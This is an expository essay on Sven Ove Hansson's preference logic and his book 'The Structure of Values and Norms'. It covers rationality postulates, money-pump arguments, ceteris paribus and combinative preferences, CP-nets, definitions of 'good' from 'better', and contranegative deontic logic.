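# Sven Ove Hansson's preference logic and "The Structure of Values and Norms"

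## Hansson's project and what he requires of a preference ordering

Preference logic is the formal study of what follows when one thing is better than another, or when two things are equally good. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, has worked on it since the 1980s. *The Structure of Values and Norms* (Hansson 2001) revises 18 of his papers and joins them into one theory with two parts. Part I, on values, covers the comparative words "better" and "equal in value to", how a person's preferences change, and the one-place words "good" and "bad". Part II, on norms, covers "ought", permission, moral dilemmas, systems of rules and legal rights.

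The field was then about forty years old. In 1957 Sören Halldén added two connectives, "better" and "equally as good as", to ordinary propositional logic and proposed axioms for them. In 1963 Georg Henrik von Wright proposed five principles and a procedure for deciding whether a statement about preferences is a logical truth. Later writers tested such principles against examples, and many remain unsettled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025).

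Hansson wanted a single formal representation of values and norms, both at a given moment and as they change. He gives two reasons in his preface. The first is that such a representation may clear up old philosophical questions, such as how the value of a whole relates to the value of its parts. The second is that economists, lawyers and decision theorists already use formal models of preference, often on foundations that nobody has examined closely.

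### The case for formalising

The book opens with a fairly modest defence of formal methods. Hansson regards formalisation as a form of idealisation, which means deliberately simplifying something complicated in order to understand part of it. Philosophers already do this before they use symbols. They routinely treat "John ought to", "it is a duty for John to" and "John has an obligation to" as synonyms, although ordinary speakers sometimes accept one of these phrases but not another. Hansson thinks that most of the distortion usually occurs in this move from common speech to regimented prose, and that the further step into symbols mainly adds a demand for mathematical skill.

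A theory of goodness, unlike a physicist's theory of heat, has no measurements to support it. The physicist can therefore disregard the everyday notions of warm and cold, but a theory of goodness is justified only by clarifying what people already mean by "good". It must depart from ordinary usage enough to gain precision, but stay close enough to remain about the same subject. More than one idealisation can do this, and Hansson regards the different ones as complementary.

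Formalization mostly makes the theorist write down assumptions that informal talk leaves tacit. For example, nobody can define a preference relation without saying which options it compares, though people argue about preferences as if this were obvious. Formal work also raises questions that would otherwise hardly come up, such as whether "good" can be defined in terms of "better", or whether a list of valid principles is complete. Hansson admits that formalization has dangers too, since a logician can get stuck inside one model and spend years on puzzles that the model created. He counts the so-called paradoxes of deontic logic, the logic of "ought", among these puzzles.

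His view of counterexamples is more contentious. Throughout the book he assumes that logically equivalent sentences are interchangeable. Suppose you prefer receiving 100 tomorrow to receiving 50. "I receive 100" is logically equivalent to "I receive 100 and someone robs me of everything the day after, or I receive 100 and nobody does". By substitution, you must prefer that disjunction to receiving 50, but it does not sound preferable, because the wording suggests that each half is better than receiving 50. Hansson grants that the result is odd but keeps the assumption, because without it the formal structure would lose much of its simplicity and strength, and he thinks removing an oddity does not justify that loss.

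Other philosophers have set stricter standards. Nicholas Rescher held that an acceptable formal analysis must end in full agreement with ordinary conceptions. Hector-Neri Castañeda held that simplicity should decide only between theories that account for exactly the same data. Hansson's standard seems more workable, because no tractable model of values would meet Rescher's. But it makes his theory harder to refute, because a critic has to show both that a counterexample is real and that fixing the theory would not complicate it much.

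### The basic concepts

A preference relation needs a fixed set of options, called an alternative set. The options can be objects, states of affairs or whole possible worlds, but they must be mutually exclusive, so that none is compatible with or included in another. The basic relation on the set is weak preference, written A ≥ B, which means that A is at least as good as B. The other preference notions are defined in terms of it.

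- Strict preference, A > B: A ≥ B holds and B ≥ A does not.
- Equal value, A ≡ B: both A ≥ B and B ≥ A hold.
- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≥ B or B ≥ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C.

When neither A ≥ B nor B ≥ A holds, the ranking has a gap. A tie is a judgment that two things are equally good, so someone who has never compared two wines has a gap in their ranking rather than a tie.

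Transitivity can fail in milder and more serious ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has a standard example of each. In the milder case, a drinker compares a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the cup before. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she values them equally, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Equal value is therefore intransitive, but her strict preferences do not form a cycle. In the more serious case, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is better and the other balls are equally good. She likewise prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, so her strict preferences form a cycle (1 > 2 > 3 > 1).

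Preferences over mutually exclusive options are called exclusionary. Many everyday preferences instead compare states of affairs that can hold together, such as having a dog and having a cat. Hansson calls these preferences combinative. Preferring a dog to a cat can mean at least three things: having a dog and no cat is better than having a cat and no dog; for someone who already has a cat, adding a dog is better than leaving things as they are; or, for someone who already has a dog, having only the dog is better than having both. Hansson derives combinative preferences from exclusionary ones, so his requirements for the exclusionary ranking affect the rest of the theory.

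### What a choice requires of a ranking

Economists commonly assume that a rational person's preferences are complete and transitive. Hansson requires neither property, partly because of the idealisation just described. Isolating a person's values from her beliefs and emotions is a large simplification, and expressing them as a two-place relation is another. In the chapter *Exclusionary Preferences*, Hansson thinks rationality can hardly require that these two steps can be carried out in only one way and without distortion.

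Hansson's main argument, in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference* (1996), starts from two principles. The first is that cases in which preferences guide choices settle the logic of preference, and the second is that a rational person avoids spending excessive effort comparing options. He concludes that a single decision calls for postulates much weaker than completeness and transitivity. The stronger postulates follow only if the same ranking must also guide choice after some options have dropped out.

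Hansson's example in the book is a shopper choosing among three brands of ketchup. She prefers A to both B and C but has never compared B with C. She can still buy A, and tasting B against C would take time and money without changing today's purchase. The comparison becomes useful if she expects the shop to run out of A. Suppose A is missing on one visit in twenty, and getting the better of the two remaining brands instead of a random one is worth 20 cents to her. Then knowing how B compares with C is worth about a cent per visit, and whether she should bother depends on how many visits she expects to make. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of options. Ten brands make 45 pairs, though nine comparisons are enough to confirm that one brand beats all the others.

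When two options are compared and no larger choice depends on the comparison, Hansson requires only that every option be at least as good as itself. For choice from a larger set, one way to reconstruct his argument is that a ranking guides choice when the set has a top group. This group contains at least one option, its members are all equal in value, and each is strictly better than everything outside it. In the ketchup case, the top group is A alone, and the condition does not restrict how B and C compare. If there were more inferior brands, the ranking could even contain a cycle among them.

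A stronger requirement is that every non-empty subset of the alternatives also has a top group. Completeness follows from the pairs. In {B, C}, either both options are in the top group, and so equal in value, or one is strictly better. Transitivity follows from the triples. If X ≥ Y and Y ≥ Z but not X ≥ Z, then Z > X by completeness. X cannot be in the top group of {X, Y, Z}, because it would have to equal or beat Z. Y cannot be in it either, because it would have to be strictly better than X, which X ≥ Y rules out. Z would then be alone at the top and strictly better than Y, which contradicts Y ≥ Z. So a ranking that guides choice from every subset is complete and transitive, in line with the result of the 1996 paper.

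The strength of this argument depends on how much we mean by "guides". A laxer rule would let the chooser take any option that no other option beats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rule yields a choice from every subset exactly when the ranking contains no strict cycle. Gaps in the ranking don't prevent a choice, and neither does the coffee drinker's intransitivity. Someone who accepts the laxer rule can therefore grant that rankings must serve many different choices and still reject completeness. A defender of the stricter reading can reply that the laxer rule lets a shopper left with B and C take either one, but her preferences don't help her decide between them.

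### The money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is different. Frank Ramsey had the basic idea in the 1920s, and Donald Davidson and colleagues developed it in 1955. In one example, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any exchange that gets her a stamp she prefers. She walks into a shop with stamp A.

1. The dealer offers C for A plus 10 cents. She accepts, and now owns C and has paid 10 cents.
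2. The dealer offers B for C plus 10 cents. She accepts, and now owns B and has paid 20 cents.
3. The dealer offers A for B plus 10 cents. She accepts, and is back where she started, 30 cents poorer.

Nothing in her preferences prevents further trades. The recent book *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a job candidate who starts with a contract for a full professorship, pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps, and ends up with the same contract.

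The argument needs two assumptions. The options must combine with money to form composite options such as "stamp C and 10 cents paid", and each preferred exchange must be worth some non-zero payment, whatever has happened before. The first assumption is harmless for stamps but much less so for choices between careers or public policies that nobody can trade back and forth. The second is plausible for any one exchange, since a real improvement ought to be worth some tiny sum, but more doubtful over a whole series, because a collector who has paid 30 cents for her own stamp may well stop paying. She might also avoid the loss by foreseeing the third offer and turning down the first, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, construct a series of offers meant to exploit an agent who does look ahead.

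Even if the money pump works, it does not establish full transitivity. The dealer can profit only from a cycle of strict preferences, and the coffee drinker has no such cycle. One proposed extension uses lotteries and a dominance principle to cover intransitive preferences that are not cyclic. Mongin (2018) accepts the principle for the sake of argument but finds the extension limited in scope, because suitable lotteries do not exist for every such case. He adds that Hansson made essentially the same objection in 1993 to an earlier extension that used options with several attributes. The basic pump also fails against a shopper with a gap in her ranking, because she has no strict preference between B and C and so no reason to pay to swap one for the other.

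Both arguments depend on which alternatives are available. The dealer exploits the collector by offering her a choice between just two stamps at each step, the one in her hand and one other. If she also owned a fourth stamp that she liked better than all three, her ranking would settle a single choice among the four, and the cycle would matter only once that stamp was unavailable. Hansson's approach makes this condition explicit and needs no dealer. When A, B and C are the only options, the cycle is already a defect because it leaves her with no best stamp to choose. Hansson later made even this less of an obstacle by proposing, in *Preference-based choice functions*, a general method for deriving reasonable choices from any preference relation, including those with gaps and cycles.

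Davidson also had an argument that does not involve trading. He asked what it would mean to measure length with numbers if "longer than" were not transitive. He thought the same problem arose for "preferred to", unless someone could find or invent another answer. The coffee drinker's preferences allow one. Each cup can be assigned a number so that she prefers one cup to another exactly when its number exceeds the other's by more than a fixed threshold of perception. The numbers then have a clear meaning, although equal value is intransitive. No fixed threshold can represent the ornament buyer's strict cycle, however.

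### Three kinds of gap

Whether a gap in a ranking is worth closing depends partly on whether it can be closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three cases.

Some gaps in a person's preferences have exactly one resolution. She lacks information or has not thought about the matter, and tasting or reflection would lead her to one particular answer. Other gaps have several possible resolutions, and which one she would reach is not determined beforehand. A third group has none, typically because the options differ in ways she cannot weigh against each other. For example, she may be unable to say whether the death of two particular acquaintances would be worse than the death of a particular friend, or whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

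The argument about the effort of comparing options fits the first two cases well, because the gap can be closed and the question is whether doing so is worth the effort. It fits the third case badly. Someone who may one day have to choose between the pyramids and the panda has good reason to want a ranking of them, but no amount of effort will produce one. Hansson's argument explains why completeness would be useful to her, but it doesn't show that she is irrational for lacking it.

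### Two objections

A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the account interesting and possibly correct, but under-defended. In the reviewer's version of the ketchup story, the shop stocks ten brands and the shopper has tried three. On Hansson's view, she has no ranking of the untried Brand D relative to her favourite. On the conventional revealed-preference view, her preferences reflect how comparisons would come out if she made them. If she would rank D first after tasting it, she already prefers it without knowing. Her ranking could then have been complete all along, and the costs Hansson describes would be those of discovering it.

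The reviewer concedes that it is odd to think of people's choices as guided by preferences they are unaware of. That helps Hansson, but a better reply is that a hidden complete ranking requires every gap to have exactly one resolution, which some psychologists deny. Payne, Bettman and Johnson argued in 1993 that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, under the influence of context and framing. If the shopper would favour D after one tasting procedure and her old brand after another, there is no single fact about which she preferred beforehand. But where any fair tasting would give the same result, a hidden complete ranking and an incomplete one predict the same behaviour in the shop, and the choice between them depends largely on which makes for the better overall theory.

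The other objection is that weighing comparison costs is itself an evaluation. The figure of 20 cents in the ketchup case was only the shopper's own estimate of what a better ketchup is worth to her. To decide whether a finer ranking is worth the effort, she must rank "compare further" against "stop here". If rationality postulates need a justification in terms of costs, this second ranking presumably needs one too, which threatens a regress. We can stop the regress by leaving the weighing informal and intuitive, but our intuitions about which comparisons are worthwhile may be no firmer than our direct intuitions about transitivity, in which case the appeal to costs gains little.

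The regress looks less serious than the vagueness. Whether to compare further or stop is a choice between two options, so a single judgment settles it. The higher-level ranking need not be complete or transitive over any larger set, so the strong postulates are not needed again at that level. In practice people also stop comparing out of habit, without ranking anything, and a theorist can judge the habit sensible without supposing that the shopper calculated whether to stop.

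The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Hansson has no measure of comparison costs, and his argument cannot make the postulates more certain than the estimates behind it. But the argument does tie the strength of the postulates to how often the set of options is likely to shrink, which can be investigated. An economist modelling households whose budgets and shops change every week has a reason to assume a complete and transitive ranking. A committee that will choose once, from five fixed proposals, has much less reason to rank the four it will reject.

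## Comparing states of affairs that can hold together

Musical preferences can be ambiguous in the same way as "I prefer a dog to a cat." *Constructing Combinative Preferences* (Hansson 2001) describes a listener who prefers orchestral to chamber music and Baroque to Romantic music. We cannot tell from this how she ranks Baroque chamber music against a Romantic symphony. We would need an account of how preferences between features relate to preferences between whole pieces.

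### Parts first or wholes first

Hansson takes a holistic approach, in which a person ranks wholes and her preferences between parts follow from that ranking. In the aggregative approach, the parts have values that determine the value of the whole, for instance by addition.

Suppose a person will have exactly one pet, a dog or a cat, and will live in a house or a flat. She values the four combinations as follows.

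| | House | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 |
| Cat | 6 | 4 |

If values added up, no values for the parts could produce both of her preferences, since preferring the dog in a house would require a dog to be worth more than a cat, and preferring the cat in a flat would require the opposite. A defender of aggregation can add a bonus for the combination of dog and house, but a theory with a correction for every combination is in effect assigning values to wholes. Where the parts don't interact, however, aggregation needs far fewer values. Ten independent yes-or-no features need only ten, rather than one for each of their 1,024 combinations.

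Earlier holists such as Rescher and von Wright took the wholes to be possible worlds, which settle every question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach is general and elegant but cognitively unrealistic, because nobody can deliberate about anything close to a complete world.

In *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), Hansson uses smaller wholes, "contextually complete" alternatives that cover only the aspects under consideration. There must be at least two alternatives, and each must be consistent. If one contains a statement, every other must contain either that statement or its negation. The pet owner's four combinations qualify because each specifies the pet and the dwelling and leaves everything else open. In *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* (2002), Hansson also allows alternatives to represent the combinations of actions open to a person,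 so they need not describe worlds.

### Deriving a preference between parts

Hansson starts the derivation by removing the overlap between p and q. As a first approximation, he translates "p is better than q" into "p and not q is better than q and not p". So "a dog is better than a cat" becomes "a dog and no cat is better than a cat and no dog".

Von Wright's earlier analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives some support to this translation. Someone who prefers dogs to cats and has one of each would rather lose the cat than the dog. If she has neither, she would rather get only a dog than only a cat. If she has only the dog, she would rather keep it than swap it for a cat, and if she has only the cat, she would rather swap it for a dog. All four attitudes compare having only a dog with having only a cat.

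The translation doesn't cover a cat owner who also wants a dog, so she would have to state her preference in full. In *Everything Else Being Equal*, van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008) mention an extended criticism by Jennings, who concluded that the principle behind the translation concerns choice rather than preference.

Sometimes "p and not q" is impossible. Nobody can have a dog and no pet, for example. Hansson therefore defines an amended expression, p/q:

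- If at least one alternative contains p without q, p/q is "p and not q".
- Otherwise, p/q is simply p.

"A dog is better than a pet" then becomes "a dog is better than a pet that is not a dog", which is what a speaker would normally mean.

This fallback affects contraposition, the principle that if p is at least as good as q, then not-q is at least as good as not-p. When no fallback is needed, contraposition holds because both statements compare "p and not q" with "q and not p". It can fail when p implies q. For example, "a dog is at least as good as a pet" compares dogs with other pets, while "no pet is at least as good as no dog" compares having no pet with having some other pet. A dog lover who would rather have a cat than no pet accepts the first and rejects the second. Hansson discusses contraposition in *What is ceteris paribus preference?* and uses examples to argue that his results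 agree with ordinary intuitions.

Each side of the comparison may still cover several alternatives, since a dog can come with a house or with a flat. A representation function, f, selects the pairs that matter. In every pair ⟨A, B⟩ that it selects, p/q is true in A and q/p is true in B. The derived preference is then:

p ≥ q if and only if A ≥ B for every selected pair ⟨A, B⟩.

Different choices of f give different kinds of preference. Hansson's main example, in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (2001), comes from buying furniture. He recalls telling his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He was comparing tables with much the same height, wood, finish and price, not claiming that every round table would beat every square one. So for a ceteris paribus preference, f selects pairs that are as similar as possible apart from the features being compared.

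For the pet owner, f pairs the two house alternatives with each other and the two flat alternatives with each other. The dog has the higher value in the house, 10 to 6, but the lower value in the flat, 0 to 4. So neither pet is at least as good as the other, ceteris paribus. She does prefer a house to a flat, because the house is better with either pet.

Although she has ranked all four alternatives, the ranking of pets derived from them is incomplete. The ketchup shopper could complete her ranking by tasting another brand, but the pet owner has no comparisons left to make. Whether she prefers a dog or a cat depends on where she lives.

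### When the choice cannot wait

That answer doesn't help her much if she must choose the pet today but won't choose the dwelling until next month. In *Decision-Guiding Combinative Preferences*, Hansson (2001) notes that people with limited cognitive capacities often need to compare whole groups of alternatives. He distinguishes a prognostic approach, which tries to predict later decisions, from an agnostic approach, which treats them as completely open.

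On the prognostic approach, she weights each alternative by its probability. Let h be the chance that she ends up in a house, whichever pet she gets. The dog is worth 10h and the cat is worth 6h + 4(1 − h), or 4 + 2h, so the dog is better when h is greater than one half. The choice of pet might also affect where she lives. If she would have an 80 percent chance of a house after getting a dog but only 40 percent after getting a cat, the dog is worth 8 and the cat 4.8.

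She has no probabilities to use on the agnostic approach. Hansson concentrates on "extremal" rules, which depend only on the best and worst alternatives compatible with each option.

| Rule | Comparison | Result for the pet owner |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Worst cases | Cat, 4 to 0 |
| Maximax | Best cases | Dog, 10 to 6 |
| Interval maximin | Worst cases, with best cases as tie-breaker | Cat |
| Interval maximax | Best cases, with worst cases as tie-breaker | Dog |
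| Doubly maximising | At least as good in both best and worst cases | Neither |
| Max-min weighted | δ × best case + (1 − δ) × worst case | Dog if δ is greater than one half |

The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the best case. It has the same threshold as h here only because each pet has two alternatives and the better one is always the house. The two numbers are otherwise unrelated, since δ describes her attitude to risk and h is a forecast.

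Hansson thinks people have underestimated how extreme maximin is. Suppose a lottery has two tickets, one of which wins a million while the other wins nothing. A ticket holder's worst outcome is winning nothing, so by maximin she must be indifferent between owning a ticket and owning a worthless piece of paper. Interval maximin avoids this result by using the best case to break the tie. But it is only a small improvement, because even a tiny gain in the worst case still outweighs any gain in the best case.

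### Cholera, cancer and the choice of aspects

Rainer Trapp's example of cholera and cancer is a problem for ceteris paribus preferences. A person may prefer getting cholera to getting cancer, but not in a world where doctors can cure cancer but not cholera. If the alternatives were possible worlds, some of the selected pairs would come from worlds like that one, and the preference would fail, as would nearly all everyday preferences.

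Hansson responds to the example by saying that his alternatives cover only the aspects under consideration. A speaker who prefers cholera takes present-day medicine for granted, so the set contains no alternative in which cholera is incurable. This is a plausible account of what speakers mean, but it depends heavily on the choice of aspects, and Hansson gives no clear procedure for choosing them. The pet owner prefers the dog if she considers only houses, but the preference disappears once she includes flats. A theorist who could drop aspects at will could rescue almost any preference from a counterexample.

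Van Benthem, Girard and Roy distinguish "all else being equal" from "all else being normal". Someone who prefers red wine to white except with fish has a "normal" preference. An "equal" preference must hold both with fish and without it, as long as the meal is the same on both sides of the comparison. The cholera preference seems to mix the two, since it assumes the normal state of medicine and then holds other things equal, such as the patient's age. In effect, Hansson's choice of alternatives imposes a normality condition before the ceteris paribus comparison begins.

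Van Benthem and colleagues also leave the choice of normal conditions to the modeller, so the vagueness isn't unique to Hansson. It would be sensible to fix the aspects before eliciting preferences and to use the same ones for all of a person's comparisons.

### Similarity without a measure

Hansson represents similarity by a four-place relation, "A is at least as similar to B as C is to D". He rejects measuring similarity by counting the statements on which two alternatives agree, because the count depends on which statements we treat as basic. If we replace "house" with "has a garden", "has its own front door" and "has no upstairs neighbours", the dwelling counts three times as much as the pet. He studies the logical properties of the relation but doesn't explain how to measure similarity.

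This is harmless in the original pet example, because every alternative has an exact counterpart. But suppose that no house on the market allows cats. Three alternatives remain: dog in a house (10), cat in a flat (4) and dog in a flat (0). If f selects only the most similar pair, it compares the two flats, and the cat is preferred. If f matches every alternative with its nearest counterpart, it also compares the dog in a house with the cat in a flat. The dog has the higher value in that comparison, so the preference for the cat disappears. Logic alone doesn't determine which reading of "everything else being equal" is right, and Hansson develops three specific versions of his general format.

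### Numbers that an ordering lacks

Probability weighting needs more information than a ranking contains. Suppose we change the cat's values from 6 and 4 to 9 and 8. The order of the four alternatives stays the same, but the dog is better only if the chance of a house exceeds eight ninths. With values of 2 and 1 for the cat, the threshold falls to one ninth. Max-min weighting also needs this information, whereas maximin and maximax give the same results for all three pairs of values.

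According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual remedy is to derive the strength of a preference from choices between lotteries, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. We could offer the pet owner a gamble between a dog in a house and a dog in a flat, and ask what chance of the house would make the gamble as good as a cat in a flat for certain. If she answers 40 percent, the cat in a flat is worth 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

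But she must now rank lotteries as well as the original alternatives. Even a scale that records only the order requires her ranking to be complete and transitive. Hansson does not require this of preferences in general, so weighted preferences fit rather awkwardly into his theory.

### The missing dominance rule

Hansson's agnostic rules do not include dominance, under which p is at least as good as q if every alternative with p is at least as good as every alternative with q. Unlike maximin and maximax, dominance guarantees that someone who chooses p can't do worse than she would have with q. The pet owner's preference for a house satisfies dominance because her worst house alternative (6) is better than her best flat alternative (4), but neither pet dominates the other.

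However, dominance leaves many pairs of states of affairs unranked. If p covers alternatives worth 0 and 10 and q covers one worth 5, neither is at least as good as the other. Many of Hansson's formal results, including some about "ought", assume a complete relation, and it is unclear how many would still hold under dominance.

A smaller technical problem is that the rule, taken literally, violates Hansson's minimal requirement that everything be at least as good as itself. A dog in a flat is worse than a dog in a house, so "having a dog" would not be at least as good as "having a dog". We can fix this by stipulation. Hansson's general format can also accommodate dominance between options that exclude each other, since f may select every pair. The omission therefore looks more like a gap in his treatment of decisions than a flaw in the framework.

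Another kind of dominance compares options case by case. Decision theorists know max-min weighting as the Hurwicz criterion, and *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) explains that it conflicts with the natural principle that a person should strictly prefer an option that is always at least as good as another and sometimes better. Suppose the pet owner could also live on a houseboat. A dog is worth 10 in the house, 5 on the boat and 0 in the flat, and a rabbit is worth 10, 2 and 0. The two pets have the same best and worst values, so they tie for every value of δ, although the dog is never worse and is better on the boat. All the extremal rules in the table give this tie because they ignore the cases between the best and the worst.

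This seems a more damaging objection than the omission of full dominance. The pet owner can see without probabilities that the dog is at least as good wherever she lives. A rule for people without probabilities should not ignore that information.

### Later logic and computer science

Van Benthem, Girard and Roy replace degrees of similarity with exact agreement. The modeller lists the statements that must stay constant, and two states belong to the same class if they agree on all of them. The logic then compares only states in the same class. In one of their examples, a person prefers her raincoat to her umbrella whether or not she has her boots. She would rather have the umbrella with boots than the raincoat without them, but those states are in different classes, so this doesn't count against her ceteris paribus preference.

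Within each class, every state on the preferred side must be better than every state on the other. With "house" on the list, the pet owner again prefers neither animal. With an empty list, all states fall into a single class, and the test becomes a strict version of dominance. Dominance and ceteris paribus preference are thus the same test with different lists. The three logicians give a complete set of axioms for finite lists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the general case with infinite lists is still open.

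They credit the "equal" reading to von Wright, and the division into classes to 1994 work by the computer scientists Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman. In a survey of related research, van Benthem (2008) refers readers to Hansson's book for complete coverage of preference logic. He evidently knew and respected the book, but that doesn't show that the new logic grew out of it.

Computer scientists have used the same idea to store preferences compactly. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a diagram with one node for each variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that preferences about the second depend on the value of the first. Each node has a table that ranks its variable's values for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. These rankings hold ceteris paribus.

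The pet owner's network has an arrow from dwelling to pet, and its tables contain three statements:

- A house is better than a flat.
- In a house, a dog is better than a cat.
- In a flat, a cat is better than a dog.

We can recover her whole ranking by changing one variable at a time. She ranks a dog in a house first, then a cat in a house, a cat in a flat, and a dog in a flat. To find the best outcome, we choose the dwelling first and then the best pet for it. The tables save more space as the number of variables grows. If ten yes-or-no variables each depend on at most two others, at most forty table rows replace a ranking of 1,024 outcomes.

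A CP-net derives a ranking of wholes from conditional preferences between their parts, whereas Hansson derives preferences between parts from ranked wholes. Because a CP-net gives no part a value of its own, it avoids the conflict that made simple addition fail in the pet example.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CP-nets are used in recommendation systems and product configuration. *A Ceteris Paribus Deontic Logic* shows how similar frameworks from artificial intelligence can store obligations and permissions.

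A CP-net's ranking can still have gaps. Suppose another person prefers a house to a flat and a dog to a cat, and neither preference depends on the other variable. Her network ranks a dog in a house first and a cat in a flat last, but it doesn't rank a cat in a house against a dog in a flat. To compare those two, she would have to say whether the dwelling or the pet matters more to her, which a ceteris paribus statement cannot express.

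## Defining good, bad and ought from better

"Better" compares two things, whereas "good", "bad" and "ought" each apply to one. If "better" can define the others, a theory of values and norms needs only one basic notion. G. E. Moore had held that nobody can define "good". Brogan (1919), in *The Fundamental Value Universal*, answered that "betterness" may or may not be definable, but that goodness and badness certainly are, in terms of betterness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his definitions into symbols:

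- p is good if and only if p > not-p.
- p is bad if and only if not-p > p.

In 1966 Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa started instead from neutral states of affairs, which are neither better nor worse than their negations:

- p is good if and only if p > q for some q such that q ≡ not-q.
- p is bad if and only if q > p for some q such that q ≡ not-q.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a traveller can go to the beach (worth 10), go to the mountains (10) or stay at home (0), and compares states of affairs by their best cases. Going away is better than staying at home, so it is good on Brogan's definition. Going to the beach is neutral, because its best case is worth 10 and so is the best case of not going there, which is going to the mountains. Every neutral state in this example has a best case of 10, so going away is not better than any of them and is not good on Chisholm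 and Sosa's definition.

The example also shows a fault in Brogan's definition. Hansson calls a predicate positive if it applies to everything at least as good as something it applies to. "Good" should be positive, since nothing can be too good to be good. But Brogan's definition makes only going away good, although going to the beach is equal to it in value.

Hansson's own definition removes this fault and does not require a complete ranking. A state p is good if and only if every state at least as good as p, p itself included, is better than its own negation:

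p is good if and only if, for every q, if q ≥* p then q > not-q.

The star means that q may be linked to p through a chain of comparisons, so the definition doesn't presuppose transitivity. It also works when there are gaps in the comparisons, because states with no such link to p don't affect the test. Similarly, p is bad if every state that p is at least as good as, directly or through a chain, is worse than its negation. For the traveller, going away is no longer good, but staying at home is still bad.

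Whether someone judges a state of affairs to be good depends on how she compares it with others. Hansson (2001) leaves the method of comparison open in *Monadic Value Predicates*, because people use "good" both when making decisions and when comparing things ceteris paribus.

More generally, these definitions may make goodness too comparative. If the traveller could choose only between the beach at 10 and the mountains at 9, Brogan's and Hansson's definitions would both make the mountains bad, so she could not consistently call both holidays good. In *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'* (2016), Gustafsson objects that earlier definitions of this kind exclude some reasonable theories of value simply through what they take the words to mean. Erik Carlson has proposed definitions meant to avoid this, but Gustafsson is not persuaded.

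In 2014, Hansson and Liu instead defined "better" in terms of "good" and "bad". They proposed that x is better than y if, when x and y are the only alternatives, either x is good and y is not, or y is bad and x is not.

### Ought as what holds in the best worlds

Modern deontic logic began with a 1951 paper by von Wright. The standard version, which the logician Bengt Hansson named in 1969, selects the best possible worlds and says that p ought to be the case if and only if p holds in all of them. With "O" for "ought", three axioms capture it:

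- If Op, then not O(not-p).
- Op and Oq both hold if and only if O(p and q) holds.
- O(p or not-p).

Von Wright rejected the third axiom. Sven Ove Hansson points out in his 2013 chapter *Alternative Semantics for Deontic Logic* that later logicians accepted it mainly because it is convenient. He thinks it makes little sense to tell someone that morality requires her to either drink a glass of water or not drink it.

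Hansson mainly criticizes a principle he calls necessitation: if p entails q, and p ought to be, then q ought to be. The principle follows if what ought to be is whatever holds in all the best worlds, since q holds in every world where p does.

Hansson gives the example of someone who ought to take a boat without the owner's consent and use it to rescue a drowning person. Doing this entails taking the boat without consent, so by necessitation she has a duty to do that too. Hansson denies that she has this duty in isolation. The results of necessitation look worse in other cases. If you ought to help an assaulted person, it follows that there ought to be an assaulted person. If a police officer ought to know that Smith robbed Jones, it follows that Smith ought to have robbed Jones, because nobody can know what is false.

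Necessitation also causes trouble when duties conflict. Suppose Op and O(not-p) both hold. The principle of agglomeration, which is half of the second axiom, combines them into a duty to do the impossible, O(p and not-p). A contradiction entails everything, so by necessitation everything becomes a duty. We can avoid this by denying that duties ever conflict, by dropping agglomeration or by dropping necessitation. In 1974 Brian Chellas dropped agglomeration. He used several sets of ideal worlds, one for each moral standard, and counted p as a duty if it holds throughout at least one set. This is technically the easiest repair and it permits conflicts, but it doesn't solve the problems in the boat and assault examples, so Hansson drops necessitation instead.

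### The contranegative ought

"Ought" differs from "good" in that something can be at least as good as a duty without being a duty. If you ought to return a borrowed car on time, returning it on time, washed and with a full tank, is better but not a duty. Similarly, if you have a duty to visit your sick aunt, visiting her and entering her flat left foot first is equally good, but you have no duty to enter that way.

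Hansson compares failures instead. An "ought" is contranegative if it satisfies this condition:

If Op and not-p ≥ not-q, then Oq.

For example, if you ought to work hard, and being drunk at work is worse than not working hard, then you ought not to be drunk at work. If "permitted" means "not something you ought to refrain from", the condition is equivalent to saying that anything at least as good as something permitted is also permitted.

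In one possible counterexample, Karen is short of money. She gives to Oxfam every month and owes money to a rich relative. Stopping the donations would probably have worse consequences than not repaying the relative, yet only the repayment seems to be a duty. Hansson replies that we should compare the actions, not their consequences. We would say afterwards that it was bad of her not to repay the loan, but probably not that it was bad of her to stop giving.

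This reply saves the principle, but it makes "worse" sound much closer to "more wrong", so people can't use the principle to work out their duties from an independent ranking of outcomes. Hansson doesn't promise that they can. He claims only that statements about norms and statements about values can apply to the same cases, not that they have the same meaning. He also observes that best-world logic suits consequentialist ethics, while a ranking of actions suits theories on which actions matter in themselves.

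In an early version of the theory, *Preference-Based Deontic Logic (PDL)*, Hansson (1990) defined "ought" as "wrong that not" and assumed that anything worse than something wrong is also wrong. He proved that adding one principle, that whatever occurs only together with something wrong is itself wrong, yields all of standard deontic logic, provided that it is possible to do nothing wrong. In later work, he traced the difference between his theory and standard deontic logic to the preference relation. For a complete and transitive relation, every contranegative "ought" satisfies necessitation exactly when p ≥ q holds whenever q entails p. This condition is implausible, because stealing to save your child from starving entails stealing but need not be worse than stealing.

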